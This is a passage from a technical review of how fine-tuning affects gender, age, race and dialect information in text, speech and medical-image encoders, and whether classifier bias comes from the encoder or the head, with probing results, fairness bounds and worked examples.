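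Their results for mention detection suggest the same thing. RoBERTa-base classified 98.5% of tweets correctly and BERT-base 93.6%, and the gender and age of the tweets' writers were harder to predict from RoBERTa. Accuracy for gender was 63.6% with RoBERTa and 69.6% with BERT. For age, which had five categories and a chance level of 20%, it was 22.7% and 42.3%. Two encoders with different pre-training aren't enough to establish a link, but we would expect this pattern if fitting the labels better leaves less room for other information.

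### Resolving pronouns makes gender stereotypes easier to read

Fine-tuning on coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person or thing, gives the clearest increase in demographic information. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on it, compression rose from 0.96 to 1.98, compared with 0.83 for the untrained baseline. Assuming the probe is equally confident about every example, a compression of 1.98 corresponds to a probe accuracy of about 89%, or about 80% if the suspected mismatch of units also affects these values.

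Unlike the probe for biographies, this one predicted whether a profession is stereotypically male or female. Its input was the vector of a profession word, such as "secretary", in a sentence with the pronouns masked. To prevent memorization, Orgad and colleagues tested it on professions that it had not seen in training. The increase therefore means that the encoder associates professions with a gender more strongly, not that a particular person's gender is easier to read from it.

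The simple account explains this case well. In "The physician hired the secretary because she was busy", an association between "secretary" and "she" helps the model guess who was busy, and the guess will often be right if the training text follows the stereotype. When Orgad and colleagues added copies of the training examples with the male entities replaced by female ones, compression after fine-tuning was only 1.50. This is still well above 0.96, so correlations in the data explain only part of the increase. The rest may come from the task itself, because matching "she" to the right person requires attention to gender even in balanced text, and the encoder may extend that attention to profession words.

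### One speech encoder, two tasks

Speech offers a better test of whether the task determines what information stays, because researchers can train the same encoder on the same recordings for two very different tasks. In *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the encoders wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM either to transcribe speech or to identify the speaker. They then probed every layer for characteristics of speakers who were not in the probe's training data. Simple linear probes tended to memorize individual speakers, so the researchers added a penalty to discourage this.

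After transcription training, gender and age became much harder to read in the later layers, but dialect, ethnicity and whether someone was a native speaker stayed about as readable as before. After training to identify speakers, gender and age stayed readable through the later layers, often more so than in the pre-trained encoder. This makes sense because pitch varies with gender and age and helps tell people apart, but doesn't affect which words they say. A transcription model has to map different pronunciations of a word to the same spelling, and recognizing an accent may help with that.

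*Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?* (2026) reports a similar contrast. In transcription models, the similarity between speakers' vectors matched human judgements less and less well in the deeper layers, while in a model trained to represent speakers the match remained stable.

The account doesn't explain everything Herron and colleagues observed. Accents distinguish speakers too, yet training to identify speakers did not make dialect or native-speaker status easier for probes to detect. They suggest that these characteristics depend more on word choice and phrasing than on the sound of the voice. Their probes also barely detected ethnicity in some models, so there was little that training could have removed.

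Fine-tuning may also move gender information within a representation without removing it. A speech encoder produces one vector for each frame, a short slice of audio. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow, 2024) probed ten evenly spaced frames in each recording. In the pre-trained wav2vec 2.0, gender was easy to read from almost all of them. In the last four layers of the model fine-tuned for transcription, probes on the middle frames did little better than chance, but those on the first and last frames still worked. Probing only a middle frame would therefore miss the gender information that remained. The first and last frames often contain silence. Krishnan and colleagues think that fine-tuning cleared gender out of the middle frames to make room for linguistic information, and that the model stores auxiliary information at the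 ends.

Krishnan and colleagues then removed linearly readable gender information from every layer to see whether transcription depended on it. On audiobooks, wav2vec 2.0 transcribed 2.76% of words wrongly before the removal and 2.77% after. They describe the effect as slight overall, but the error rate of HuBERT, another speech encoder, rose by 40%, from 2.07% to 2.90%. They didn't compare this with removing an unrelated direction, so we can't tell whether HuBERT used gender or whether the procedure damaged something else.

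### Race in chest X-ray models

Researchers had found that models trained to detect disease in chest X-rays also reveal a patient's race, and had concluded that the models probably use it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) tested this conclusion in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. They probed disease models for self-reported race, then did the same with networks that could not have learned anything about race from X-rays. The results below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of a group gets a higher score for that group than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance.

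| What the encoder had learned | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary photographs, no X-rays | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Race could be predicted about as well from an encoder trained to detect disease as from one trained only on ordinary photographs. When Glocker and colleagues trained an encoder on race, sex and disease together, the average AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than with disease alone, so a network of this size could have encoded race much more strongly.

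Glocker and colleagues conclude that successfully predicting race from a disease model's features can't show that the model uses race. The same features may help predict both race and disease, with different weights, just as features that detect edges and textures would help with almost any question about an image. That could also be why so much information about race could be recovered from tweet encoders trained for mention detection.

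The simple account would predict a fall here, since race had only a weak relationship with disease in these data. In each of the three racial groups, 8% to 10% of scans showed no abnormality. Two effects may cancel out, if training on X-rays makes all their details easier to read while the disease labels shrink the irrelevant ones. The account fits the results for age better, since age is strongly correlated with disease. When Glocker and colleagues plotted the directions in which the disease model's representations vary most, younger patients clustered near the scans without abnormalities, while sex and race formed no obvious pattern.

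Later models still carry this information. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) found that sex and age could be decoded from every model tested. Race was harder to decode. A small neural network could predict it from the representations, but a linear probe failed on some models.

### Does a disease model use age, or does disease look like ageing?

Correlation with the label raises a further problem in medicine, because the attribute and the disease can look alike. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. If removing age from the representations makes glaucoma harder to detect, the classifier may have been treating older-looking eyes as diseased, or the removal may have taken some real signs of glaucoma with it. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, calls the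 first a shortcut and the second an overlap, and proposes a way to separate them:

1. Freeze the encoder, train a linear disease classifier on its representations, and measure the AUC.
2. Find the direction from the average younger patient to the average patient aged 60 or over, and the direction from one sex to the other. Remove both from every vector, retrain the classifier, and record the loss in AUC.
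3. Pair each diseased patient with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years. Repeat the first two steps on these pairs only.
4. Shuffle the ages and sexes among the paired patients and remove the resulting directions instead. This measures how much AUC falls when one removes any two directions. Subtract it from the loss in step 3, and average the result over 20 different pairings.

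Within the pairs, age and sex no longer predict who is ill. If a classifier used them only as a shortcut, removing age and sex information should leave its performance on the pairs almost unchanged. If the disease itself resembles ageing, removing age information should still reduce performance, because that also removes signs of the disease.

Sharma applied the test to three encoders on each of four problems: glaucoma in two collections of retinal photographs, PAPILA and ODIR-5K, and an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Removing age and sex lowered the AUC in all 12 cases, by between 0.008 and 0.090. In PAPILA and for fluid around the lungs, pairing patients by age alone made the loss negligible. In four other cases, a small loss remained until Sharma also paired patients by sex, which brought every remaining loss within 0.001 of zero. PAPILA yielded only 79 pairs,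 too few to match on sex as well.

The loss in step 4 can be large enough to mislead. In an early layer of one chest X-ray encoder, removing age and sex from the matched pairs caused a loss of 0.023, which looks like an overlap, but removing shuffled attributes caused a similar loss of 0.024.

Sharma checked the method on constructed cases with known answers. Choosing younger healthy patients for comparison widened the age gap from 5.3 to 9.3 years, which nearly doubled the ordinary loss but left the matched loss unchanged. Sharma also created an artificial overlap by shifting diseased patients' vectors half a standard deviation in the "older" direction. The test detected it, with a matched loss of 0.007 in the retinal data and 0.024 in the X-rays. However, a pure shortcut produced a false overlap of up to 0.005 in three of six trials with one encoder, so Sharma treats anything below 0.005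 as undetectable. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation fell below that threshold in the retinal data, with a loss of 0.004. The test therefore rules out a large resemblance between disease and ageing but could miss a moderate one.

The amount of age or sex information in an encoder's representations did not predict how much the classifier relied on it. On PAPILA, a linear probe explained 65% of the variation in age from the representations of RETFound, an encoder pre-trained on retinal images, and 34% from those of DINOv2, which was pre-trained on ordinary photographs. But removing age and sex information reduced performance more for DINOv2 (by 0.090) than for RETFound (by 0.057). All of these encoders were frozen, so the reliance on age and sex can't come from fine-tuning them. It arose when a linear classifier learned from data in which age or sex predicted disease.

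A classifier can depend little on an attribute that correlates strongly with the label. Age and sex alone predicted cataract in ODIR-5K with an AUC of 0.725, better than they predicted glaucoma. But cataracts are easy to see, and the classifiers still reached an AUC of about 0.96 on patients of matched age. Removing age and sex lowered their AUC by only about 0.01 before matching and by essentially nothing after it. Correlation therefore matters to the extent that the attribute gives the model information it can't easily learn from the image.

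### Fine-tuning on a small dataset where age predicts disease

Sharma also fine-tuned the last four of RETFound's 24 layers, with a new linear head, to detect glaucoma, three times for each retinal dataset. PAPILA has only 420 eyes, and its healthy patients are younger than those with glaucoma. ODIR-5K has 6,713 eyes and a weaker link between glaucoma and age. Sharma calculated the rank correlation between the classifier's glaucoma score and age in eyes without glaucoma, where the disease can't explain a link.

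| | PAPILA, frozen | PAPILA, fine-tuned | ODIR-5K, frozen | ODIR-5K, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all eyes | 0.826 | 0.827–0.837 | 0.827 | 0.910–0.912 |
| AUC, eyes matched by age | 0.784 | 0.716–0.738 | 0.815 | 0.899–0.901 |
| Correlation of score with age, no glaucoma | 0.259 | 0.465–0.499 | 0.107 | 0.145–0.152 |

On PAPILA, fine-tuning barely changed the overall AUC, but the score's correlation with age almost doubled. Among patients of similar age, the fine-tuned model was worse at detecting glaucoma than the classifier on the frozen encoder. On ODIR-5K, fine-tuning improved detection both overall and among patients of similar age, and the correlation with age rose only slightly. The datasets differ in both size and the strength of the link with age, so the experiment can't show which of these explains the different results.

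The comparison may also mix layers, which Sharma doesn't discuss. The frozen figures for PAPILA appear to come from layer 16, because a classifier on the last frozen layer reached an AUC of 0.860, while the fine-tuned head reads the last layer. Part of the rise in the correlation with age could therefore come from the change of layer. A new head trained on the frozen last layer would be a proper baseline. Removing age and sex from the last layer lowered AUC by about 0.04 both before and after fine-tuning, so by that measure dependence on them did not increase.

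The result also doesn't show that fine-tuning put more age information into the encoder, because the correlation involves the classifier's output, and Sharma doesn't report how well a probe could predict age from the fine-tuned representations.

### Larger language models

Most of the results for text come from BERT and its relatives. Decoder language models such as Llama and Qwen, which generate text one token at a time, can also work as classifiers with a head attached to the last token's vector. Nobody appears to have probed such a model for gender or race before and after fine-tuning it for classification.

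*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to expect similar behaviour. It found that fine-tuning decoder models made task information easier to read and changed the representations most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The fall in gender information in BERT was also largest near the output. But the paper measured no demographic attributes, so it can't show whether fine-tuning makes them harder or easier to read.

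*The Dialect Tax* (2026) compares the scores that reward models, which are language models trained to score texts, give to the same content in Standard American and African American English. Eight models showed a consistent difference between the dialects and two did not, but the preferred dialect changed with the type of task. In one developer's reward models, the average gap was 0.41 in favour of Standard American English with the base version of Llama 8B, and 0.19 in favour of African American English with the instruction-tuned version. These are differences in output, and a model's preference could reverse without any change in how easily a probe can detect the dialect.

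## Can the head be biased if the encoder holds little demographic information?

Yes, but the encoder limits how biased the head can be. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that the remaining bias comes from the head. For that to be true, the head must treat women and men differently even though gender is hard to read from the vectors it receives. This is possible only if the vectors contain some gender information, though very little is enough.

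### What no head can do

The head receives only the vector h that the encoder makes from the biography. By the data processing inequality, the head's prediction can't contain more information about gender than h does. This also holds within a single occupation. If the vectors of female surgeons have exactly the same distribution as those of male surgeons, any head will label the same share of both as surgeons. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) proves the equivalent result for whole groups: if a representation has the same distribution in both groups, so do the outputs of any algorithm that uses it.

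Exact equality is rare, so it is more useful to know how large a gap a given amount of gender information permits. For any occupation y,

|TPR(men, y) − TPR(women, y)| ≤ 2b − 1,

where b is the best balanced accuracy that any probe could achieve when predicting gender from h among people whose true occupation is y. The proof turns the occupation classifier into a gender probe:

1. Take only the true surgeons. Guess "man" for everyone whom the classifier labels a surgeon and "woman" for everyone else.
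2. These guesses are right for a share TPR(men) of the men and a share 1 − TPR(women) of the women.
3. Their balanced accuracy is the average of the two shares, which is ½ (1 + TPR(men) − TPR(women)).
4. The guesses depend only on h, so the best probe does at least as well. Therefore b ≥ ½ (1 + gap), which rearranges to the bound. If women have the higher TPR, swap the guesses.

McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, derived this bound for the share of each group that receives a positive decision, and showed that some classifier always reaches it. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, extended it to error rates among people with the same true label, the version that applies to TPR gaps. They imagine a company that sells representations to a customer who may want to discriminate. If that customer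 can't produce a large gap, neither can one who merely doesn't care about fairness. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) states the same limit in terms of total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Here that distance equals 2b − 1.

### How little information is enough

McNamara and colleagues also used entropy to derive a limit on the TPR gap from compression. If an occupation has equal numbers of women and men, and C is the compression of gender within it, the largest possible gap is 1 − 2p, where p is the error rate below ½ at which a gender label takes 1/C bits to encode.

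| Compression within the occupation | Largest possible TPR gap |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 points |
| 1.01 | 12 points |
| 1.05 | 26 points |
| 1.1 | 35 points |
| 1.5 | 65 points |
| 2 | 78 points |
| 4 | 92 points |

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's plot runs from 0 to over 23, so readers couldn't distinguish a compression of 1.05 from 1.00 by eye. The gaps that researchers find on Bias in Bios don't require compression much above 1.00. In *Balancing the Scales*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2024) trained an ordinary head on a frozen BERT-base and measured a root mean square gap of 16.4 points across occupations. A gap of that size in one occupation requires a balanced accuracy of only 58%, or a compression of about 1.02.

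Fine-tuned encoders contain far more gender information than that. Orgad and colleagues measured a compression of 4.12 for their fine-tuned RoBERTa, on a test set balanced by gender within each occupation. With balanced genders, the best probe's error rate is at most half the average number of bits per label, so the limit, averaged over occupations, is at least 1 − 1/4.12, or about 76 points. The version fine-tuned on scrubbed biographies had a compression of 1.70, which puts the limit at 41 points or more. If the suspected mismatch of units inflated both compression values, these minimums fall to about 65 and 15 points. Fine-tuning did reduce gender information, but the encoders kept enough for the head to be substantially biased.

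These figures are minimums because b is the balanced accuracy of the best possible probe, and a real probe may do worse. McNamara and colleagues point out that someone who wants a representation to look fair has an incentive to test it with a weak learner. Even when the head is linear, a linear probe can underestimate the limit. With 28 occupations, the head labels someone a surgeon if the surgeon score is higher than the 27 others, so the surgeon region can have many boundaries, while a linear probe has only one. Suppose that along some direction all male surgeons are at 0, half of the female surgeons are at −2 and the other half are at 2. The best linear probe has a balanced accuracy of 75%, which suggests that the gap can't exceed 50 points. But a head whose surgeon region runs from −1 to 1 would correctly classify all the male surgeons and none of the female ones, a gap of 100 points.

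### An example with surgeons

Suppose a head computes a single surgeon score from h and labels everyone above a cut-off as a surgeon. The mean score is 1.0 for male surgeons, 0.5 for female surgeons, and −1 for both men and women in other occupations. Within each group, the score is normally distributed with a variance of 1. The score is the only part of h that differs between women and men.

| Cut-off | TPR, men | TPR, women | Gap | Others labelled surgeons |
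|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98% | 93% | 4 points | 50% |
| 0 | 84% | 69% | 15 points | 16% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 4% |
| 2 | 16% | 7% | 9 points | 0.1% |

The best way to guess a surgeon's gender from h is to say "man" if the score is above 0.75, halfway between the two means. This is right 60% of the time, and an ideal probe would achieve a compression of about 1.05. Most researchers would call this encoder almost free of gender information. Yet with the cut-off at 0, the classifier misses 31% of the women and 16% of the men, a gap of 15 points. The bound on this gap is 2 × 0.6 − 1, or 20 points, and the classifier reaches it when its cut-off is at 0.75.

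Moving the cut-off from 0 to −1 shrinks the gap from 15 points to about 4 without changing the encoder, but the classifier then labels half of the people in other occupations as surgeons. Since the same encoder can go with a large or small gap, measuring the encoder alone can't predict the size of the gap.

The bound limits the difference between the two rates but not their ratio, which Steed and colleagues used to measure disparity. In the example, men's TPR is 1.2 times women's at a cut-off of 0 and 2.4 times at a cut-off of 2, even though the difference is smaller there. McNamara and colleagues prove a separate limit for ratios, and warn that a representation can satisfy the limit on the difference and still allow a ratio far from 1.

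### Gender fully readable, and no gap

The opposite case is just as easy to construct. Let h consist of two numbers. The first measures how surgical a biography is and, among true surgeons, has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 for both genders. The second is +1 for men and −1 for women. A probe can now read gender perfectly, and the bound allows a gap of 100 points. The actual gap depends on how much weight the head gives to the second number (the first has a weight of 1, and the cut-off is at 0):

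| Weight on the gender number | TPR, men | TPR, women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 0 points |
| 0.25 | 89% | 77% | 12 points |
| 1 | 98% | 50% | 48 points |

An experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues comes fairly close to this case. They trained a head on frozen BERT vectors with a loss that gave women and men equal total weight in each occupation. The root mean square gap was 7.1 points. It was 7.2 when they added each person's gender to the head's input, and 7.4 when they instead removed the difference between the average vectors of women and men. These results differ by less than the variation between random seeds, so making gender easier or harder to read apparently did not affect this head's gap.

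The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, and the 7-point figure is still not zero. Gender is almost fully readable from frozen BERT vectors, so adding it supplies little new information. Removing the difference in averages also doesn't necessarily hide gender from a head with a hidden layer, like the one in this experiment.

### Three meanings of "bias in the head"

A head could be biased because it gives weight to a direction that still carries gender. In the last table, this is the change in weight from 0 to 0.25. *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) describes this kind of bias in a network trained on census data to predict whether people have a high income. In a two-dimensional plot of the network's representations of 500 people, men and women mostly occupied different areas, which overlapped with the areas for high and low income. Du and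 colleagues argue that ordinary training leads the head to use this correlation.

A badly placed cut-off is a different fault. In the surgeon example, the head computes only how much someone resembles a surgeon and has no separate measure of gender. The gap arises because female surgeons are closer to the cut-off on average, so more of them fall below it. Removing a gender direction from the head's weights wouldn't help, because the only direction that differs by gender is also the one that identifies surgeons.

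The third possibility is that the head has correctly learned a rule from skewed labels. In the training data described in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022), 14.8% of the 8,829 surgeons and 49.4% of the 26,648 physicians are women. If gender is unrelated to the rest of the text within each occupation, learning that a person is a woman multiplies the odds of surgeon over physician by 14.8/49.4, or 0.30. For a man, the factor is 85.2/50.6, or 1.68. When a biography fits both occupations equally well apart from its pronouns, the most accurate probability of "surgeon" is therefore 63% for a man and 23% for a woman. A head that minimizes its training loss will move towards this rule if h contains the pronouns, and better optimization will not correct it.

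Such a rule favours the more common gender in each occupation, and the gaps on Bias in Bios follow this pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues found correlations of 0.71 to 0.86 between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women, across three types of classifier with and without scrubbing. One of the three has no learned encoder. It is a linear classifier trained on a vector recording which words occur in a biography, and its correlation was 0.85 with ordinary biographies and 0.74 with scrubbed ones. Everything this classifier learned is in the head, but all of its information about gender is in the input vector, so its bias is in the head and also depends on the representation.

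Han and colleagues also trained heads on frozen representations of tweets to predict sentiment. When 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English, the gap between the dialects was 39 points. Discarding tweets until each sentiment had equal numbers from both dialects reduced the gap to 13 points and raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 72.5% to 75.9%. The encoder was the same in both cases, so the 26-point difference must come from what the heads learned.

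These meanings overlap, because skewed labels can lead a head to give weight to a gender direction or end up with a poor cut-off. Each meaning also requires the vectors of women and men in the same occupation to differ. By the data-processing argument, a head can't create a disparity from identical distributions, but it could turn a small difference into a substantial gap, which is the most plausible reading of Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's proposal. The proposal can't mean that fine-tuning removes every gender difference within occupations, because then there would be no TPR gap to explain.

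The argument concerns whole populations, so a gap in a small test set can still be due to chance. Bias in Bios has only 136 female rappers, and a typical test set includes about 34 of them. If the true TPR is 80%, the measured rate for these women has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

### The gender information that occupation implies

Any encoder that predicts occupation well must retain some information about gender, because occupation is a clue to gender.

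In Bias in Bios, guessing gender from the true occupation alone is right about 63% of the time, as calculated earlier. The numbers of women and men in each occupation, which Eshuijs and colleagues list for 393,423 biographies, also give the floor in bits. Encoding a gender label takes 0.996 bits on average, or 0.901 when the occupation is known, so occupation supplies about 0.095 bits, which corresponds to a compression of 1.11. Nurses account for about a third of this information, although they are 5% of the people. The floor could be slightly lower for an encoder that supports 85% accuracy on occupation instead of 100%.

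Going below the floor reduces accuracy. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that if a classifier gives a label to equal shares of two groups, its error rates on the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the shares that truly have the label. In Bias in Bios, 9.5% of the women and 0.8% of the men are nurses. If a classifier labelled the same share of both as nurses, its two error rates would add up to at least 8.7%, so it would be wrong about at least 4.3% of one gender.

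A classifier can be accurate without having a TPR gap. A perfect classifier recognizes 100% of female nurses and 100% of male nurses, so its TPR gap is zero. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes this point about equalized odds, the requirement that true and false positive rates be the same for both groups. The gender information that occupation implies therefore raises a probe's score without making a TPR gap possible.

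### Why one overall probe score can mislead

An encoder can permit a smaller TPR gap than another even though a gender probe scores higher on it. If an encoder gives everybody in an occupation the same vector, a gender probe on all the biographies is 63% accurate, but among surgeons it can do no better than chance, so the encoder permits no TPR gap. The encoder in the surgeon example permits a gap of 20 points, although the best probe is only 60% accurate among surgeons.

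A probe can also understate how much gender information h holds. Suppose one direction in h is positive for male surgeons and female nurses, and negative for female surgeons and male nurses. If the four groups are equally large, a linear probe on that direction can predict gender no better than chance overall, although a probe trained on either occupation alone could predict it perfectly.

The relevant quantity is the gender information that remains in the encoder's representations once the true occupation is known. *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* (2020) shows that reducing it encourages equalized odds. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's compression values apparently include the gender information that occupation implies, while Orgad and colleagues remove that information by using a balanced test set. Even then, an average across occupations can hide one in which gender is much easier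 or harder to detect than in the rest.

One solution is to train a separate probe for each occupation and report its balanced accuracy. Another is to give a single probe the true occupation along with h, as Madras and colleagues do when they train against equalized odds. Separate probes can overfit when an occupation has few examples. The training data of Han and colleagues contain only 88 female rappers, and a linear probe with 768 weights could memorize the gender labels of that many women and an equal number of men. Its score on new biographies might then greatly understate how well gender can be predicted from h.

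For a linear head, probing the 28 occupation scores instead of all 768 numbers in h reduces this problem. The head's prediction depends only on these scores, so the same bound applies to them and is at least as tight. If gender among surgeons could be predicted with 90% accuracy from h but only 60% from the scores, the encoder would allow a gap of up to 80 points, but the head's weights would reduce that limit to 20. The choice of cut-offs would then determine how much of those 20 points appeared in the predictions.

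## What happens when only the head is retrained?

If the encoder is frozen, retraining the head doesn't change the biographies' vectors. So if two heads on the same frozen encoder produce different disparities between women and men, the difference must come from what the heads learned. This makes retraining the head the most direct test of Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's proposal that the remaining bias comes from the head. Conversely, if several encoders get heads trained on the same data, any difference in disparity comes from the encoders.

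Orgad and colleagues ran both kinds of test in 2022 with RoBERTa-base and Bias in Bios.

### Four heads on one encoder

One experiment froze the pre-trained encoder and trained a linear head on its vectors, using four versions of the training data and five random seeds.

| Training data for the head | Accuracy | Correlation of TPR gaps with share of women | Average TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 82.4% | 0.84 | 11.0 points |
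| Rarer gender repeated until numbers are equal | 81.5% | 0.44 | 5.5 points |
| Biographies discarded until numbers are equal | 83.1% | 0.16 | 5.8 points |
| Scrubbed biographies | 80.7% | 0.81 | 11.3 points |

The averages are the paper's totals of absolute gaps divided by the 28 occupations.

Discarding biographies to balance the data roughly halved the average gap and nearly eliminated its link with the gender balance of occupations, while accuracy rose slightly. Gender could still be read almost fully from the encoder (compression of 10.12), so the whole improvement came from the head.

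The remaining 5.8 points probably overstate the real disparity. By a rough calculation, a classifier with no true gaps would still show an average gap of about 3 points, because the test data for some occupations include very few people of the rarer gender.

Scrubbing did nothing for this head, which could still learn to associate the remaining hints of gender with the unbalanced occupations.

### New heads trained on the original data

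For the reverse test, Orgad and colleagues froze the encoders they had fine-tuned on each version of the data, then trained a new head for each encoder on the original biographies.

| Data for fine-tuning | Correlation before | Correlation after | Average gap before | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 0.76 | 0.78 | 8.5 points | 8.9 points |
| Rarer gender repeated | 0.73 | 0.81 | 7.7 points | 9.3 points |
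| Biographies discarded | 0.32 | 0.70 | 5.7 points | 7.7 points |
| Scrubbed biographies | 0.70 | 0.71 | 7.2 points | 7.1 points |

"Before" results use the head from fine-tuning, and "after" results use the new head. In the top row, which is a control, the new head was trained on the same data as the old one and behaved much the same, so retraining alone doesn't explain the changes in the other rows.

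Fine-tuning the encoder on data balanced by discarding biographies had seemed to reduce disparity the most, but training a new head brought most of it back. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing, meaning that the classifier's outputs become fairer while the encoder keeps the gender information that allows a new head to become biased again. They found that disparity returned least after scrubbing, where compression was lowest (1.70), and that the final gaps were largest after repeating biographies, where compression was highest (8.52).

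Replacing the head did not bring back the whole gap, however. The average gap ended at 7.7 points, compared with 8.9 for the control, so about a third of the improvement remained. Fine-tuning on balanced data must have altered the encoder somewhat too.

The scrubbing result is weaker evidence than it appears. The correlation was already 0.70 before the head was retrained, compared with 0.76 without debiasing, so there was little for retraining to restore. The compression of 1.70 also appears to have been measured on scrubbed test biographies. If the new head was tested on scrubbed text too, it had no pronouns to use, regardless of how fine-tuning had changed the encoder.

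Together, the two experiments suggest that the choice of encoder matters much more when the head's training data are skewed than when they are balanced. With heads trained on the original, skewed data, the average gap was 11.0 points on the encoder without fine-tuning, 8.9 on the one fine-tuned on original biographies, and 7.1 on the one fine-tuned on scrubbed biographies. With heads trained on balanced data, it was 5.8 on the encoder without fine-tuning and 5.7 on the one fine-tuned on the same balanced data, although sampling noise could hide a small difference.

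The correlations between compression and disparity fit this. Compression accounted for only 5% of the variation in the total TPR gap when the heads were trained on different data, but 45% when they were all trained on the original data. With DeBERTa, a related encoder, the share rose from 0% to 20%. The pattern doesn't hold for gaps in false positive rates, where the share fell from 35% to 5%. The encoder fine-tuned on data balanced by discarding examples ended with the largest of these gaps, despite its fairly low compression of 3.57.

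"Superficial" is also slightly unfair, because the gaps really are smaller for anyone who deploys the classifier with its balanced head. The disparity returns only if someone trains another head on skewed data, and then both the data and the encoder contribute to it.

Orgad and colleagues never put a balanced head on the encoder that they had fine-tuned on the original biographies. This would be the most direct test of Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's proposal, which is about that encoder. Balanced heads worked on the encoder without fine-tuning, which suggests that they would work here too, but fine-tuning could also have linked gender and occupation in ways that a linear head can't undo.

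### Pronouns and professions

In coreference resolution, the encoder played a larger part. Orgad and colleagues measured how much better their models did on sentences that fit gender stereotypes about professions than on sentences that contradict them. The difference was 6.6 F1 points after ordinary training and 2.3 when the training data also included the gender-swapped copies described earlier.

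They then froze the encoders and retrained the layers above them on the original data. The difference rose to 3.7 points for the model trained with the added copies, still well below the ordinary model's 6.1 points after the same retraining. For the model trained with both the added copies and hidden names, the difference rose only from 2.4 to 2.9 points. Hiding names without adding copies gave no benefit even before retraining, when the difference was 7.3 points, and it was 7.4 afterward.

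The two tasks probably differ because of what a head can learn from their training data. In Bias in Bios, every example pairs a biography with an occupation, and many occupations are heavily male or female. The coreference data mention each profession only rarely, as Orgad and colleagues note when discussing their measures. New upper layers therefore have few chances to learn to associate secretaries with women, unless the encoder's vector for "secretary" already encodes that association.

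### Why did rebalancing fail elsewhere?

Steed and colleagues also balanced the biographies by pronoun within each occupation before fine-tuning RoBERTa-base, and found almost no effect. They discarded biographies with the more common pronoun, repeated those with the rarer one, or did both, to varying degrees. The rebalanced classifier's disparities correlated at 0.94 with those of the ordinary one.

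That correlation doesn't measure the size of the disparities, but Steed and colleagues also plot the disparity for each occupation at each degree of balance, and report little effect there too. A change in size wouldn't explain why the two papers disagree, because the correlation that fell from 0.76 to 0.32 in Orgad and colleagues' experiments doesn't measure size either.

There is a mathematical limit on how far two such correlations can diverge. Let a be the correlation between the ordinary classifier's gaps and the share of women, and b the correlation between the gaps of the ordinary and rebalanced classifiers. The correlation between the rebalanced classifier's gaps and the share of women is then at least

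ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

With a = 0.76 and b = 0.94, the minimum is about 0.5, well above 0.32. The comparison is approximate because Steed and colleagues use ratios of true positive rates, while Orgad and colleagues use differences. Still, it suggests that rebalancing changed the pattern in one set of experiments but not in the other.

The test sets are an unlikely explanation. Orgad and colleagues balanced theirs by gender and Steed and colleagues don't mention doing so, but true positive rates are calculated separately for women and men, so the number of each in the test set affects how noisy the rates are without systematically raising or lowering them.

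The training settings differed more. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned for ten epochs with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Steed and colleagues used a tenth of that rate and fewer epochs (the paper gives both three and five), so their encoder probably changed less. But this should not have made rebalancing useless, since rebalancing worked best on an encoder that didn't change.

The text is a better candidate explanation. Steed and colleagues used scrubbed biographies, whereas Orgad and colleagues kept the pronouns in their balanced data. When the text includes pronouns, a classifier trained on skewed data can learn to treat "she" as evidence against "surgeon", and balancing the data removes that correlation. Without pronouns, more of the disparity may come from differences in content between the biographies of women and men in the same job. Steed and colleagues make the related point that resampling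 doesn't change the sentences in which words appear.

This explanation can't be complete either. Differences in content exist in both versions of the text, yet balancing the unscrubbed version lowered the correlation to 0.32, while scrubbing without balancing left it at 0.70. Scrubbed text must therefore still contain clues that a classifier learns to use because of the imbalance, and balancing should have reduced their effect. Neither paper balanced both versions of the text, so the conflict is unresolved.

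It concerns only classifiers whose encoder and head train together. When the encoder is frozen, the evidence for rebalancing is more consistent. Eshuijs et al. and Han et al. both reduced the gaps by reweighting or balancing the head's training data.

### Averaging people from different groups

Balanced data remove the incentive to use gender. Du and colleagues designed a method that also removes much of the gender signal from the head's training inputs:

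1. Train the whole classifier in the ordinary way, then freeze the encoder.
2. Pair each person with someone who has the same true label but belongs to the other group.
3. Average their two vectors, and average the class probabilities that the original classifier gave them, after softening those probabilities to make them less extreme.
4. Train the head to predict the averaged probabilities from the averaged vector.

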